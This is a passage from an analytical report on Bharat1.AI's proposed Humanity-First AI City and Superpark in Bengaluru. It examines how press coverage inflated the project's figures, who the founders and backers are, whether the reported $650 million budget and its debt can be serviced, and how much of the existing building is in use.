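# Bharat1.AI's planned Humanity AI City in Bengaluru

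## What Bharat1.AI announced

Bharat1.AI is a young company in Bengaluru, the centre of India's software industry. On 17 February 2026 it announced a plan for a "Humanity-First AI City", a district where researchers and companies would develop and test software agents, robots and self-driving vehicles. The first phase is the B1 AI Superpark, a campus of 500,000 square feet. The company said the project would grow beyond that campus into a wider testbed over the following 36 months. Later accounts describe a 70-acre district for 25,000 people.

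Nearly everything published about the plan originates with the company, which announced it in a press release. IT Voice published the full text as *Bharat1.AI Unveils Plan to Build the World’s First Humanity centric AI City*. SMEStreet's *India AI Impact Summit* is nearly identical, and IANS's *Bharat1.AI to establish first-ever ‘humanity centric AI City’ in Bengaluru*, a news agency story, is a shortened version. Republic World's *Bharat1.AI Unveils Humanity‑First AI City at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) is a paraphrase that includes a line about industry leaders welcoming the plan. The release quotes one such leader, Prashanth Prakash of the venture capital firm Accel.

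Two outlets did more. Deccan Herald spoke to Umakant Soni, the company's co-founder and chief executive. In April the startup news site Inc42 published *From Brain Drain To Base Camp* (2026), with comments from the founders and from two startups that work in the building. Both startups have ties to the project. The chief technology officer of one co-founded an earlier company with Soni, and the other hopes to supply the AI City with energy. These ties are no reason to think anyone is wrong about the facts, but figures about the project usually have a single source, even when they appear in six outlets.

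### The setting

Bharat1.AI made its announcement on the second day of the India AI Impact Summit, a government event in New Delhi that ran from 16 to 20 February. The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, called the summit the first global AI summit in the Global South. IANS reported that more than 20 heads of state and over 500 AI leaders were expected to attend. The company's phrases "Humanity-First" and "moonshot for humanity" closely echo "AI for Humanity", one of the summit's official principles.

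On the day of the announcement, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of attracting as much as $200 billion for data centres (Roy, 2026, *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment*). Google, OpenAI and other companies made announcements of a quite different size that week, and some coverage treats them and the Bengaluru plan as one wave.

### The company, the Superpark and the AI City

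Three similar names cause much of the confusion about the plan. Bharat1.AI is the company that Soni, Subhashis Banerjee and Sireesh Kupendra founded in early 2026. The Superpark is its campus, inside an existing office park in eastern Bengaluru. The AI City is the 70-acre district the company wants to build, with the Superpark as its first phase.

A week after the launch, the company began using the name "Bharat1 AI Research & Innovation City", or B1 AI City, as if the district were the organisation, which made the names harder to tell apart. Entrepreneur India's *Bharat1 AI City to Set Up AI Superpark in Bengaluru* (2026) attributes the Superpark announcement to "B1 AI City" and calls Banerjee a co-founder of the Superpark, not of the company.

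Some outlets then applied the district's figures to the building. The summary at the top of Firstpost's *Nvidia partners Bharat1 AI to build AI Superpark in Bengaluru* (2026) describes a Superpark of 500,000 square feet "aiming to host 25,000 researchers", which would be 20 square feet each. Further down, the same article makes clear that the 25,000 people are planned for the AI City, which would have 4 million square feet, or 160 per person. TelecomLive's *AI superpark in Bengaluru to generate data for world models* puts the research park "in a 70-acre campus", which could easily lead readers to think the company already has the 70 acres.

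### What the press release contained

In the release, the company described the Superpark as a place for AI "model training, fine tuning and inference". An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training sets those numbers by repeatedly running data through the model and correcting it. Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model with a smaller set of data, for instance to make it better at reading medical scans. Inference is the everyday use of the model, in which someone puts in a question or an image and gets an answer. All three mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Readers can infer almost nothing about the Superpark's scale from the company's description, because training a leading model takes many thousands of GPUs working together for weeks or months, while a small team can fine-tune a modest model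 on a handful.

The company said it wants to work on agentic AI and physical AI. Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf, such as finding a flight, booking it and filing the receipt. Physical AI, such as a warehouse robot or a self-driving car, senses and acts in the physical world.

For the first phase the company set out three pieces of work:

- It would stress-test frameworks for "universal basic intelligence", its phrase for giving everyone access to AI agents.
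- It would build open world models of a city. A world model predicts how a scene will change, including in response to an action, and the company wants to build its models from multimodal data, meaning a mixture such as video, sound and sensor readings.
- It would create "validation layers", that is, ways of testing agents and robots against stated requirements before anyone puts them to wide use.

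The company would also look at linking agents to digital identity systems such as Aadhaar, India's national system of 12-digit numbers and biometrics. It listed six research partners, including groups at the Indian Institute of Science and two Indian Institutes of Technology.

The release is vaguer about timing than the coverage suggests. In it, Bharat1.AI promises "plug and play space for hosting 10000+ AI researchers & AI innovators" by the end of the year, which could mean that the space will be ready by then or that the people will already be working there. IANS took it to mean the latter. Republic World wrote that the Superpark was "expected to open by the end of this year", which would mean that it was not yet open in February. The wording clearly supports only the weakest reading, that there will be space for 10,000 people.

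The release gives no acreage for the wider district and no floor area, cost or site. It also does not state the number of GPUs or the amount of electric power.

### How the account changed

The figure of 25,000 people first appeared in the Deccan Herald interview, where Soni said the Superpark would initially house close to 10,000 researchers and later "scale to 25,000 globally". Taken literally, the 25,000 would be a headcount across several places, or perhaps a network of members.

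Within a week, the same number was applied to a single district in Bengaluru, in connection with a partnership with Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the GPUs used for AI. The Hans India's *Nvidia Teams Up with Bharat1 to Launch Massive AI Superpark in Bengaluru*, online by 24 February, gives all the large figures: 70 acres, nearly 4 million square feet of commercial research space, about 25,000 people and nearly one exabyte of "4D data" a year. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes, and "4D" usually refers to three-dimensional recordings that also capture change over time. The article describes the Superpark as "already constructed and operational". This conflicts with Republic World's opening date, though a misreading of the release would explain the conflict.

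Nvidia's role was smaller than the headlines implied. According to The Hans India, Nvidia offered software, its "accelerated computing stack", technical advice and eligibility for Nvidia Inception, its support programme for startups, though the same article referred to "Nvidia's Bengaluru AI Superpark". No account of the partnership mentions a sum of money from Nvidia or a number of chips. Entrepreneur India quoted an Nvidia director, Tobias Halloran, on the promise of Indian startups and what Nvidia gives founders. The quotation is good evidence that Nvidia is involved, but it doesn't confirm the 70 acres or the 25,000 people, because Halloran mentioned neither.

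Inc42's *From Brain Drain To Base Camp* put the building's full capacity at 7,000 to 8,000 people, fewer than the 10,000-plus the company had promised, and counted over 25 startups working there. Banerjee now planned to launch the 70-acre city "in future". Inc42 also cited earlier reports of $650 million for the AI City and expected it to be built over "the next couple of years".

Soni gave the most expansive description in a keynote that Entrepreneur India's *TIS 2026* (2026) reported on 1 May. Soni described a "living lab" of 25,000 people, an equal number of agents and thousands of robots on 70 acres, producing one exabyte of data a year. Soni said it could "potentially become like a CERN for AI", referring to the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Between February and May, the description of the unbuilt district became more elaborate, while the capacity of the only existing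 building fell by at least a fifth.

| Claim | What it describes | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 square feet in Sarjapura, Bengaluru | Superpark | Press release in IT Voice, 17 February |
| Space for more than 10,000 researchers and innovators by the end of 2026 | Superpark | Press release in IT Voice, 17 February |
| Links of up to 400 gigabits per second to AI cloud platforms | Superpark | Press release in IT Voice, 17 February |
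| Expansion into a wider testbed over 36 months | AI City | Press release in IT Voice, 17 February |
| Close to 10,000 researchers at first, later 25,000 "globally" | Superpark | Soni in Deccan Herald, February |
| Already built and operational | Superpark | The Hans India, by 24 February |
| 70 acres | AI City | The Hans India, by 24 February |
| About 4 million square feet of research space | AI City | The Hans India, by 24 February; Entrepreneur India, 25 February |
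| About 25,000 people, or more | AI City | The Hans India, by 24 February; Entrepreneur India, 25 February |
| Nearly one exabyte of data a year | AI City | The Hans India, by 24 February; Entrepreneur India, 25 February |
| 7,000 to 8,000 people at full capacity | Superpark | Inc42 in *From Brain Drain To Base Camp*, April |
| As many agents as people, and thousands of robots | AI City | Soni in Entrepreneur India, 1 May |

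In these accounts, the company does not explicitly promise to finish the 70-acre district by February 2029. Many readers will infer that date by combining the 36 months and the 70 acres, which come from different announcements. In the release, the company committed to expanding into a testbed, and a few streets of robot trials might meet that commitment. A week later, The Hans India and Firstpost wrote only that the district would grow "over time". Inc42's "next couple of years" comes closest to a deadline, but it is vague, and Inc42 gave no completion date.

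### "First" and "largest"

The release's headline includes the phrase "World's First Humanity centric AI City". IANS changed this to "first-ever", while Republic World kept "world's first". By 25 February, Entrepreneur India had repeated a description of the Superpark as the largest innovation campus in India devoted exclusively to AI.

Bharat1.AI's project is easy to confuse with the one labelled "India's first" AI city, because both are in or near Bengaluru. The Karnataka state government plans the other project, an AI-powered township at Bidadi, outside the city, where farmers oppose it (Sridharan, *Welcome to AI city*). The Realty Today's *Karnataka Advances Bidadi AI City Plan* gives its area as nearly 9,000 acres, well over a hundred times that of Bharat1.AI's district. Inc42 listed further AI cities in preparation at Lucknow (258 acres) and Kochi (300 acres).

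The "world's first" claim is hard to test, and probably not worth testing, because Bharat1.AI coined the category and the release doesn't define a "humanity-centric" city. "Largest in India" is at least a claim about floor area, but whether it is true depends on how strictly one reads "exclusively".

### A research campus with computers elsewhere

IANS called Bharat1.AI an "AI infrastructure company", and several articles discussed its plan alongside those of data centre builders. A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power and cooling to run them. The industry measures capacity in megawatts of electric power available to the computers. Business Today's *Inside Adani’s $100 billion bet on sovereign AI infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate by the ratings agency ICRA that India's data centres had a total capacity of about 1,200 megawatts in the 2025 financial year.

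Companies that plan large computing sites normally publish GPU or megawatt figures, since computing capacity is what they are selling. Fortune's *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit* (2026) reports that, in the week of the summit, the cloud company Neysa raised money to deploy more than 20,000 GPUs, and the chip maker AMD and Tata Consultancy Services planned up to 200 megawatts. Neither the Superpark nor the AI City has a published figure for GPUs or megawatts so far. Anand's *Nvidia and Bharat1 partnership to build AI Superpark in Bengaluru* says the campus can handle "high-density compute workloads" and large-scale training, but also gives no number. The site may well have some GPUs, as Soni has said. But the release emphasises fast connections to outside cloud platforms, which suggests that the heavy computing would happen in other companies' data centres.

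The planned number of people supports the same conclusion. In September 2026 Tata's data centre subsidiary, HyperVault, announced a 1,000-megawatt campus on 264 acres in Hyderabad. The News Minute's *‘This decade is one of AI’* puts the expected employment at around 7,000 direct and indirect jobs, including construction, or about 27 per acre. Bharat1.AI wants about 357 people per acre. A site that crowded would be an office district, even if it also had other uses, and the company has mostly described offices, laboratories and streets for testing robots.

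This report first examines the people behind the plan and their money, because a district of this size needs both land and lenders. It next considers the Superpark, which is the only part that anyone can visit and whose occupancy is a fair test of the company's other forecasts. It then covers the 70 acres and the 36-month schedule, the claims about computing, network speed and power, and the research programme, including whose data and daily lives the tests would involve. The comparison with the $200 billion that India hopes to attract for data centres comes last because it depends on how much of the project is computing.

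## Who is behind the plan and how it would be paid for

Umakant Soni and Subhashis Banerjee have spent years helping AI startups get going, and Sireesh Kupendra's family rents out offices. The evidence for this experience is fairly good, but the only evidence for the funding is a reported total of $650 million, with no investor or lender named. Most of that would be debt, and office rents alone probably couldn't cover the payments.

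### The founders

Soni has the longest public record of the three. The Org's career profile, *Umakant Soni*, lists a master's degree from the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur. He co-founded the chatbot company Vimagino around 2009 or 2010 and later pi Ventures, a fund that invests in young AI companies. Its investments include Sigtuple and Niramai, which work on medical diagnosis, and the logistics software company Locus. According to SIBC's *Umakant Soni*, the Indian government nominated him as an expert to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

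Banerjee's record overlaps with Soni's. *From Brain Drain To Base Camp* credits the two of them with launching AI Foundry, a "venture studio", or a firm that starts companies as well as backing other people's. The Org lists Soni as AI Foundry's chairman and chief executive since April 2019. Their next venture, ARTPARK (the AI and Robotics Technology Park), is the best guide to what they can do because it is the closest thing either has built to the Superpark.

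They set up ARTPARK, a non-profit company, with the Indian Institute of Science, using money from the national government and the state of Karnataka. *Karnataka plans next phase of AI, robotics and deep-tech expansion*, by Lakshmi T, reported on 22 October 2026 that ARTPARK had incubated 36 companies and had 18 more in the pipeline, citing a release by the state technology minister's office. According to the release, the 36 companies had a combined valuation of more than Rs 1,700 crore (about $180 million), and Karnataka had put in over Rs 62 crore ($6.6 million) since the start. The release also ranked ARTPARK in the top two of the 23 hubs in its national research programme.

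This is a respectable record for a public incubator. But the $180 million is the price investors put on the 36 companies, not revenue or cash, and it averages about $5 million a company. The total is less than a third of what the AI City would reportedly cost.

The record also provides little evidence about borrowing, because ARTPARK grew on public grants, which it doesn't have to repay. Karnataka's whole contribution to ARTPARK is about a sixtieth of the $400 million that the AI City would reportedly borrow. Soni is no longer ARTPARK's chief executive, so its latest successes may be largely due to other people. They include an allocation of Rs 500 crore ($53 million) from a national research fund, which is for ARTPARK and not for the AI City.

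ARTPARK has its own expansion plans, including a Bengaluru Robotics and AI Innovation Zone. The two projects might cooperate, but they could also compete for the same startups.

### The family property business

Kupendra, one of the founders of Bharat1.AI, is a director of RGA Infra, his family's property company. *From Brain Drain To Base Camp* puts the property company's holdings at over 10 million square feet across India and places the Superpark inside the group's RGA Techpark. The family's ownership of the building explains how Bharat1.AI, founded in early 2026, could announce 500,000 square feet of finished space in February.

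The most detailed evidence on how strong the family business is comes from the ratings agency ICRA, which assessed two companies in *RGA Software Systems Private Limited* (2023) and *RGA Software Parks LLP* (2025). The second company succeeded the first and took over the rental business in June 2024.

They probably belong to the same family, but this is an inference. Tofler, a company data service, lists Kupendra Reddy Dasareddy as a director of RGA Software Systems since its incorporation in 2000 and of Sireesh Holdings since 2007. Many people in southern India use a parent's given name as their second name, so Sireesh Kupendra may well be a close relative. Kupendra Reddy also describes himself on his website as a builder for Bengaluru's IT industry. However, ICRA mentions neither Sireesh Kupendra nor RGA Infra, and what follows depends on this connection.

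If the connection holds, the family has experience running offices and paying off debt. RGA Software Systems owned about 3.6 million square feet in two of Bengaluru's main technology corridors, with tenants such as Accenture, Intuit and Genpact. It cut its debt from Rs 1,005 crore in March 2018 to Rs 48.8 crore in March 2023, as ICRA reported, and by February 2025 its successor had no debt. The AI City would be a familiar kind of project for the family, but several times larger. The 2018 debt is about $106 million at today's exchange rate, roughly a quarter of what the AI City would need.

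In March 2025 ICRA gave RGA Software Parks an A+, which on its scale means low credit risk, for a proposed loan of Rs 800 crore ($85 million) to fund land and a hotel in Mysore. The rating does not cover the AI City, since Bharat1.AI did not exist at the time and RGA Techpark isn't among the properties ICRA assessed. ICRA also warned that it might lower the rating if the firm took on much more debt, or if investments in related companies drained its cash. Both could happen if the firm pays for the AI City.

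### What Nvidia and Accel have contributed

Nvidia's part is to help the companies that work inside the building. Much of the February coverage made Nvidia sound like the developer, which is wrong, or at least badly misleading. Firstpost wrote of Nvidia launching "their first AI Superpark", and Anand described Nvidia and Bharat1.AI as planning the campus together.

Some of the help that The Hans India listed is worth less than it sounds. The "accelerated computing stack" is the software that lets programs make good use of Nvidia's chips, and developers anywhere can download much of it for free. The technical expertise is presumably worth more, but that depends on how many hours of engineers' time Nvidia provides, and no account gives a number. Through the Inception programme, companies in the Superpark can also reach the Inception VC Alliance, which introduces them to venture capital firms.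 These introductions are useful but don't guarantee investment. Inception is free, Nvidia takes no shares in return, and startups outside the Superpark can also apply.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to offer all this, since startups that build on its software tend to buy or rent its chips later. Its offer therefore doesn't show that it expects the 70-acre district to be built.

No published account reports that Nvidia has bought shares in Bharat1.AI. *From Brain Drain To Base Camp* predicts that the partnerships with Nvidia and others will bring "compute infrastructure", but gives no quantity. Soni said in TelecomLive that the park has GPUs, but did not say who paid for them.

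Nothing on record for Nvidia and the AI City compares with the details available for Nvidia's other deals in India. Announcements of large projects involving Nvidia usually include figures. The Indian data centre company Yotta said it would install 20,736 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs at a cost of more than $2 billion, and Outlook Business' *Yotta & Nvidia Announce $3B Deal to Deploy 20,000+ Blackwell Ultra GPUs* adds that Nvidia signed a four-year agreement with Yotta worth over $1 billion. Property deals are also documented. DIGITIMES used registration data to value Nvidia's lease of office space in Bengaluru at more than Rs 12 billion ($127 million) over its full term.

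The published accounts don't report an investment by the venture capital firm Accel, although Accel's Prashanth Prakash praised the plan in the press release carried by SMEStreet. *From Brain Drain To Base Camp* doesn't include Accel when it names the Superpark's partners. Accel may have invested without announcing it, but a young company normally mentions a well-known investor, and the press release would have been the natural place to do so.

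### Where the $650 million comes from

*From Brain Drain To Base Camp* splits the $650 million cost into $250 million of equity and $400 million of debt, but does not name the "earlier media reports" behind the figure. The Hans India, which has nearly every other large number, gives no cost. The company's spokesperson told Inc42 only that a significant investment had already gone into the Superpark, and declined to give figures. The Superpark is the existing building, so this doesn't confirm any part of the $650 million.

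Equity is what owners put into a project. They share in the profits and are the first to lose if it fails, while lenders have to be repaid with interest either way. In property, a family that contributes land can count the land's value as its equity, so the $250 million of equity could be mostly land. No account makes clear whether it is mostly land or cash. The difference is large because builders have to be paid in cash.

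The proportion of debt, about 62%, is not in itself alarming. The Adani group expects to borrow 70% to 80% of the cost of its data centre project in Visakhapatnam. But Outlook Business' *30,000 crore for 400 MW* reports that service contracts with about ten years of revenue support that borrowing. The nearest equivalent for the AI City would be long leases with large, solvent tenants, signed before construction. Startups on membership plans would reassure a bank much less.

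Reports of the $650 million don't make clear whether the money has been raised or is only a target. Fortune made that distinction in its February report on Neysa, a cloud company that is one of the Superpark's partners. It reported that Blackstone was leading a $600 million equity investment in Neysa, with Teachers' Venture Growth, TVS Capital, 360 ONE and Nexus taking part, and that Neysa was still seeking another $600 million in debt. Neysa's money is for its own GPUs, and the partnership doesn't make it available to the AI City.

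Public records could settle much of this. An Indian company that issues new shares has to report it to the Ministry of Corporate Affairs within weeks, and one that borrows against its property has to register the lender's claim, called a charge. Anyone with money at stake could start with these two filings, searching under the names of related companies as well, since developers often set up a separate company for each project. A lack of annual accounts today would prove nothing, because a company incorporated in early 2026 can run its first financial year to March 2027.

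### Is $650 million enough?

$650 million works out to about $163 (Rs 15,400) a square foot for the planned 4 million square feet. Ordinary office blocks in Indian cities generally cost well under $100 a square foot to build, excluding land and interiors. On that rough comparison, $650 million is a believable budget for the buildings, with some left for laboratories and roads. It might also cover the land, depending on the site.

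$650 million is not a believable budget for a major computing centre and everything else planned for the AI City. Yotta's GPU project alone costs more than three times as much. If the figure is right, either the AI City is mainly a property development or somebody else will pay for the computers.

### Could the rent pay for the debt?

Ecoworld, a large Brookfield office park in eastern Bengaluru, charges rent of Rs 105 per square foot a month. At that rate, Bharat1.AI's project would bring in Rs 504 crore ($53 million) a year if the company finished all 4 million square feet and tenants filled every floor. Interest on $400 million, at an assumed 10%, would be $40 million a year, so the rent seems to cover the interest with $13 million left over.

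A landlord doesn't keep all of the rent. RGA Software Systems is a good check on this, whoever owns it, because its 3.56 million square feet make it almost as large as the planned AI City. In the year to March 2023 its operating income was Rs 370 crore, and ICRA put its occupancy at 78% that August. That is about Rs 111 a month for each occupied square foot, so Rs 105 is a reasonable assumption for the AI City. But RGA's operating profit, before interest, tax and depreciation, was only 46.9% of its income. With the same margin, the AI City would have $25 million a year to pay $40 million of interest.

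| AI City, finished and full | Rs crore a year | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rent at Rs 105 per square foot a month | 504 | 53 |
| Left after running costs, at a 46.9% margin | 236 | 25 |
| Interest on $400 million at 10% | 378 | 40 |
| Interest and repayment in equal instalments over 15 years | 498 | 53 |

Repayment makes the gap much wider. Paying off the loan over 15 years would take about $53 million a year, nearly all the rent before any costs. Lenders measure this with the debt service coverage ratio, the cash available in a year divided by the interest and repayments due that year. ICRA expected RGA Software Parks to average 1.75 to 1.80, and said it could lose its rating if the ratio fell below 1.6 and stayed there. The AI City in this example has a ratio of about 0.5. To reach 1.6 with the same income, it could borrow only about $120 million.

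Some of the example's assumptions are also optimistic. At 78% occupancy, the $25 million falls to about $20 million. There is no rent during construction, and if the company drew the $400 million evenly over three years, about $60 million of interest would build up before the first tenant moved in. The rent would also have to pay for any land or computers that the $650 million doesn't cover.

Other simplifications make the plan's finances look worse than they may be. RGA's margin was higher in the year to March 2021, at 53.6%, and new buildings may be cheaper to run. At that margin the AI City would have $29 million a year, still less than the $40 million of interest. A loan at 8% would reduce the interest to $32 million, leaving a smaller gap. Rents normally rise, but if the $25 million grew by 5% a year, it would take nearly ten years to reach $40 million. Bharat1.AI could also earn money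 from other sources, such as membership fees or shares in startups that do well. Such income is hard to predict, and banks are usually reluctant to lend against it.

The plan looks more feasible if the company builds in stages. It could put up one or two buildings with its own money, fill them, and then borrow against the leases to pay for the next ones. This is an ordinary way to develop an office park. The company would need far less than $400 million of debt at the start, but the pace of the whole district would depend on how fast tenants arrive.

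### What the landlord gains

The plan benefits from having a member of a property family among its founders. Bharat1.AI has a building, and the founder's family has presumably dealt with contractors, banks and large tenants for years. Many announced technology districts have neither a building nor anyone who has managed one. The family can also be patient, because a landlord with spare floors can offer them to startups cheaply until some grow into paying tenants.

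The same link gives the family a reason to like the announcement even if the AI City never goes ahead, because an "AI Superpark" with Nvidia's name attached is easier to let than another furnished floor, and the label costs very little. Landlords in Bengaluru compete for tenants, and RGA Software Parks was 77% occupied in February 2025, with around 830,000 square feet empty. (That figure covers different properties, and RGA Techpark itself may have been fuller.) Address Advisors' *RGA Tech Park*, a broker's listing, offers a furnished floor on Sarjapur Road as "plug-and-play" space for IT companies, the same phrase Bharat1.AI used for the Superpark in its press release.

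None of this is improper, and the founders may be sincere about the larger plan, but it affects how much their spending so far can show about their commitment to it. At Rs 105 per square foot a month, a year's rent on 500,000 square feet is about Rs 63 crore, or $6.7 million. If the family lets Bharat1.AI use the space for free, the company could fairly call that a significant investment, even though no new money has come in. If Bharat1.AI pays a market rent, cash from its investors is going to a founder's family, and those investors would want to know the terms. The lease between the two companies would show which is happening, but neither has published it.

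## Whether the first building is in use

The Superpark was in use by April 2026, though probably by only a few hundred people. Bharat1.AI had promised room for more than 10,000 by the end of the year, which would give each person about a third of the space they would have in an ordinary office in the same park.

### Where it is

The Superpark occupies space in RGA Techpark, the Kupendra family's office park. The company places it in Sarjapura, but *From Brain Drain To Base Camp* calls the park "Whitefield-based". The broker Address Advisors gives the postal address as Doddakannelli, near Carmelaram, on Sarjapur Road, which mostly resolves the disagreement. Whitefield is a better-known technology district to the north, and the broker mentions it only as easy to reach from the park. Sarjapura is strictly a town further out along Sarjapur Road, so the company's description is also loose, but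 it gives the right direction. The Doddakannelli address is the best one to use when searching for leases or company registrations.

The address also includes the names of L&T and DXC Technology, two large engineering and IT companies. This suggests that the Superpark shares the site with other tenants, in which case a busy gate in the morning would be weak evidence that the Superpark is in use. Published accounts don't identify the block or floors it occupies.

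### Who had moved in by April

February news reports on the Nvidia partnership differed on whether the campus was already operating. Firstpost called it operational and referred to "already existing startups" there. On the same day, Entrepreneur India described a hub "set to take shape" and plans to launch it.

The April evidence is better because it includes a count of startups and statements from tenants themselves. *From Brain Drain To Base Camp* reports that over 25 startups had worked in the building since the February launch, and that the company expected more than 60 within the next few months. The 25 may include some that came for a few weeks and left.

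Nobody appears to have published a count since. The latest dated report on the project seems to be Entrepreneur India's 1 May account of Soni's keynote, which has no occupancy figure. The lack of news is only weak evidence of slow growth, since small companies often move offices without telling journalists. Still, Bharat1.AI sought a lot of coverage in February and would have good reason to announce that it had passed 60 startups.

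The number of people is less certain than the number of startups. If a young AI company has between 5 and 20 staff, 25 startups would bring 125 to 500 people, and 60 would bring 300 to 1,200. Even 1,200 people would be at most about 17% of the building's stated capacity of 7,000 to 8,000. It would take 700 to 800 ten-person startups to fill the building.

Larger organisations would therefore have to bring most of the people. The company has said it wants banks, universities and big firms as well as startups, and it has named partners such as Neysa, a cloud company, and Lightstorm, a network company. But a partner may have no desks in the building, and no account names a large company that has moved staff there.

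### How companies get in

A steering committee reviews applications from startups that want an office. *From Brain Drain To Base Camp* describes the process as largely by invitation, though it "remains fairly open", with a preference for deeptech, meaning companies whose products depend on new science or engineering. The membership programme has several tiers, and people can enter through a formal selection process or a buildathon, an event where teams build a working product in a short time. The company launched its first, the Build for Humanity Buildathon, in April for developers, researchers and startups.

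The published accounts leave out the fees, the names of the committee members and what each tier includes. The missing tier details matter most for judging the company's numbers, because a member might have a permanent desk, a seat on certain days or only an invitation to events.

Selective entry is also hard to reconcile with the year-end target. A committee that can choose 60 good startups in a few months would still struggle to choose enough companies to bring in 10,000 people by December, unless it mostly admitted large employers with little vetting.

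### Two early tenants

NeuroDX, one of the first startups to move in, analyses recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) to detect disorders such as epilepsy and dementia. Its main achievement is MANAS-1, a model with 400 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). According to The Indian Practitioner's *MANAS 1*, the company trained it on 60,000 hours of recordings from more than 25,000 patients and released it as open source. Users can fine-tune it for particular tasks, such as spotting signs of epilepsy.

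Nearly all of this work must predate the Superpark. NeuroDX was about three years old in April 2026 and had already launched the model by then. It had been in the building for about two months, which is hardly long enough to collect that many recordings and train on them. The computing support came from the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, not from Bharat1.AI. Telecomlive's *Deeptech firm NeuroDx develops AI brain model Manas-1* reports that the company also submitted the model to the government for evaluation.

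NeuroDX's next model would be a fairer test of what the park contributes. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build* describes plans by Intellihealth, the company behind NeuroDX, for a 20-billion-parameter model, fifty times the size of MANAS-1. The company was apparently still active this autumn, because AIKosh's *MANAS-1-small-40M*, a page in the Indian government's AI repository, shows an update to a smaller version of MANAS-1 on 27 October 2026. The page doesn't show where the company's staff were working.

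Sandeep Singh, NeuroDX's chief technology officer and an old business partner of Soni's, gave Inc42 sensible reasons for being there. He argued that few people in India work on foundational AI, so putting them in one place helps them learn from each other and makes hiring easier. He didn't mention a particular hire or result that came from the move.

Nuspark, a much younger energy startup, is better evidence that the park can help create a company. Its founders, Akanksha Kumar and Rahul Kulshreshth, met at the Superpark while they were launching the company, though one of them may have had the idea earlier. Kumar says they found mentors, customers and investors through the network there. However, Inc42 doesn't describe a product or name a customer, and Kumar hopes to sell energy to Bharat1.AI itself.

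### Would 10,000 people fit?

Dividing 500,000 square feet among 10,000 people gives 50 square feet per person. The capacity Inc42 reported gives 63 to 71. Both figures are far below what other offices provide. The closest comparison is a 374-seat furnished office in RGA Tech Park, listed by Address Advisors. The developer RMZ gives figures for a tower slightly smaller than the Superpark, and Bagmane Group's *Bagmane Rio Business Park* covers a Bengaluru building that Google occupies.

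| Office space | Square feet | People | Square feet per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superpark, company's target | 500,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Superpark, capacity in *From Brain Drain To Base Camp* | 500,000 | 7,000 to 8,000 | 63 to 71 |
| Furnished office in RGA Tech Park | 54,777 | 374 seats | 146 |
| RMZ tower | 460,000 | About 3,000 | 153 |
| Bagmane Rio | 1.6 million | Over 7,000 | At most 229 |

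The Superpark would hold about 3,400 people at the density of the office in its own park, and around 2,200 at the density of Bagmane Rio. Laboratories would lower the number further, because a robot arm and its safety fence take up the space of several desks.

Some of the gap could come from how the company measures its floor area. The broker's figure is "super built-up" area, which includes a share of lobbies, lifts and stairs. If the Superpark's 500,000 square feet counts only the space inside the offices, and assuming that usable space is 70% of the super built-up total, 50 square feet per person would correspond to about 71, which is still less than half of 146. If the 500,000 already includes the lobbies, then at the same ratio each person would have about 35 usable square feet, including a share of corridors and meeting rooms.

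Shared desks could close the gap. The Superpark's 3,400 desks could serve 10,000 members if each came in about 1.7 days a week, or 8,000 members at just over two days. Many coworking companies sell memberships on this basis, and the tiers suggest that Bharat1.AI may do the same. The Superpark could then "host" 10,000 people, but that figure would count everyone with a membership, not the number of people there on a given day. A count that included everyone who attended a buildathon could be larger still and would be an even weaker measure of how much the building is used.

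In early December 2026, the target's deadline was only weeks away. It is very unlikely that 10,000 people will be working in the building on an ordinary day by that deadline. The company seems unable to meet even its weaker promise of space for 10,000 people unless it counts part-time members.

### The example of IIT Madras Research Park

A research campus can work in India, but the best-known one grew slowly and had a university beside it. IIT Madras Research Park, in Chennai, opened in 2010 and has grown to roughly 1.2 million square feet, more than twice the size of the Superpark. The park's *Our Innovation Ecosystem* lists over 70 research and development partners, more than 200 incubated startups, over 200 laboratories and test facilities, and more than 1,300 patent filings.

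The 200 startups were incubated over about 16 years, or roughly a dozen a year. That rate isn't comparable with Bharat1.AI's 25 in two months, because incubation means helping a company through its early life, while the Superpark can count an established startup such as NeuroDX on the day it moves in.

IIT Madras Research Park in Chennai said in *IIT-Madras Research Park expects Phase Three expansion to be completed* that it expected to finish its third phase in 12 to 18 months, and named the German optics company Zeiss among its additions in the 2026 financial year. It has also launched a Rs 600 crore ($63 million) fund to invest Rs 5 crore to Rs 10 crore in individual startups. Bharat1.AI has so far offered introductions to investors, and no account mentions it having its own fund.

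The larger difference is the host university. Companies in the Chennai park can work with professors, research scholars and students at nearby IIT Madras. Titan, best known for its watches, worked with the institute on coatings and on measuring material properties. This access is a good reason for a company to rent there instead of in a cheaper office block, and it helps explain why a research park can keep its tenants.

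The Superpark has no such neighbour. Among its research partners, the Indian Institute of Science is across the city, and the Indian Institutes of Technology at Kanpur and Ropar are in northern India. Researchers can write papers together over video calls, but a startup can't easily use a professor's microscope when the lab is far away. This objection would largely be answered if one of the partners opened a permanent laboratory in the building, with its own staff and students.

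### What would show that research is going on

Daily attendance is the simplest evidence of use, and Bharat1.AI presumably already has it if staff enter with badges. An average for one ordinary month, split into permanent tenants, part-time members and visitors, would be more informative than any capacity figure. Outsiders could also look for companies that have registered the address or advertise jobs there, though a company may register an address only to receive post.

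Laboratories and shared equipment would distinguish the Superpark from a well-run coworking space. TelecomLive reported that Soni said the park has robots as well as GPUs, but the published accounts don't give the number or type of robots, or details of who can use them. An equipment list with prices and booking rules would be convincing evidence that the machines are there, since tenants would soon complain if they weren't. The name of the person who runs the laboratory would also be convincing.

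Published work will take longer, because research papers often appear a year or more after a project starts. A lack of papers in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the campus, which opened in February, is not in use. By the end of 2027 there should be some papers, datasets or open-source models from work that began in the building. The strongest evidence would come from experiments that needed the Superpark's robots or test space, because a team could do most other AI research from any office with a good internet connection.

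## Whether the 70-acre district can be built in 36 months

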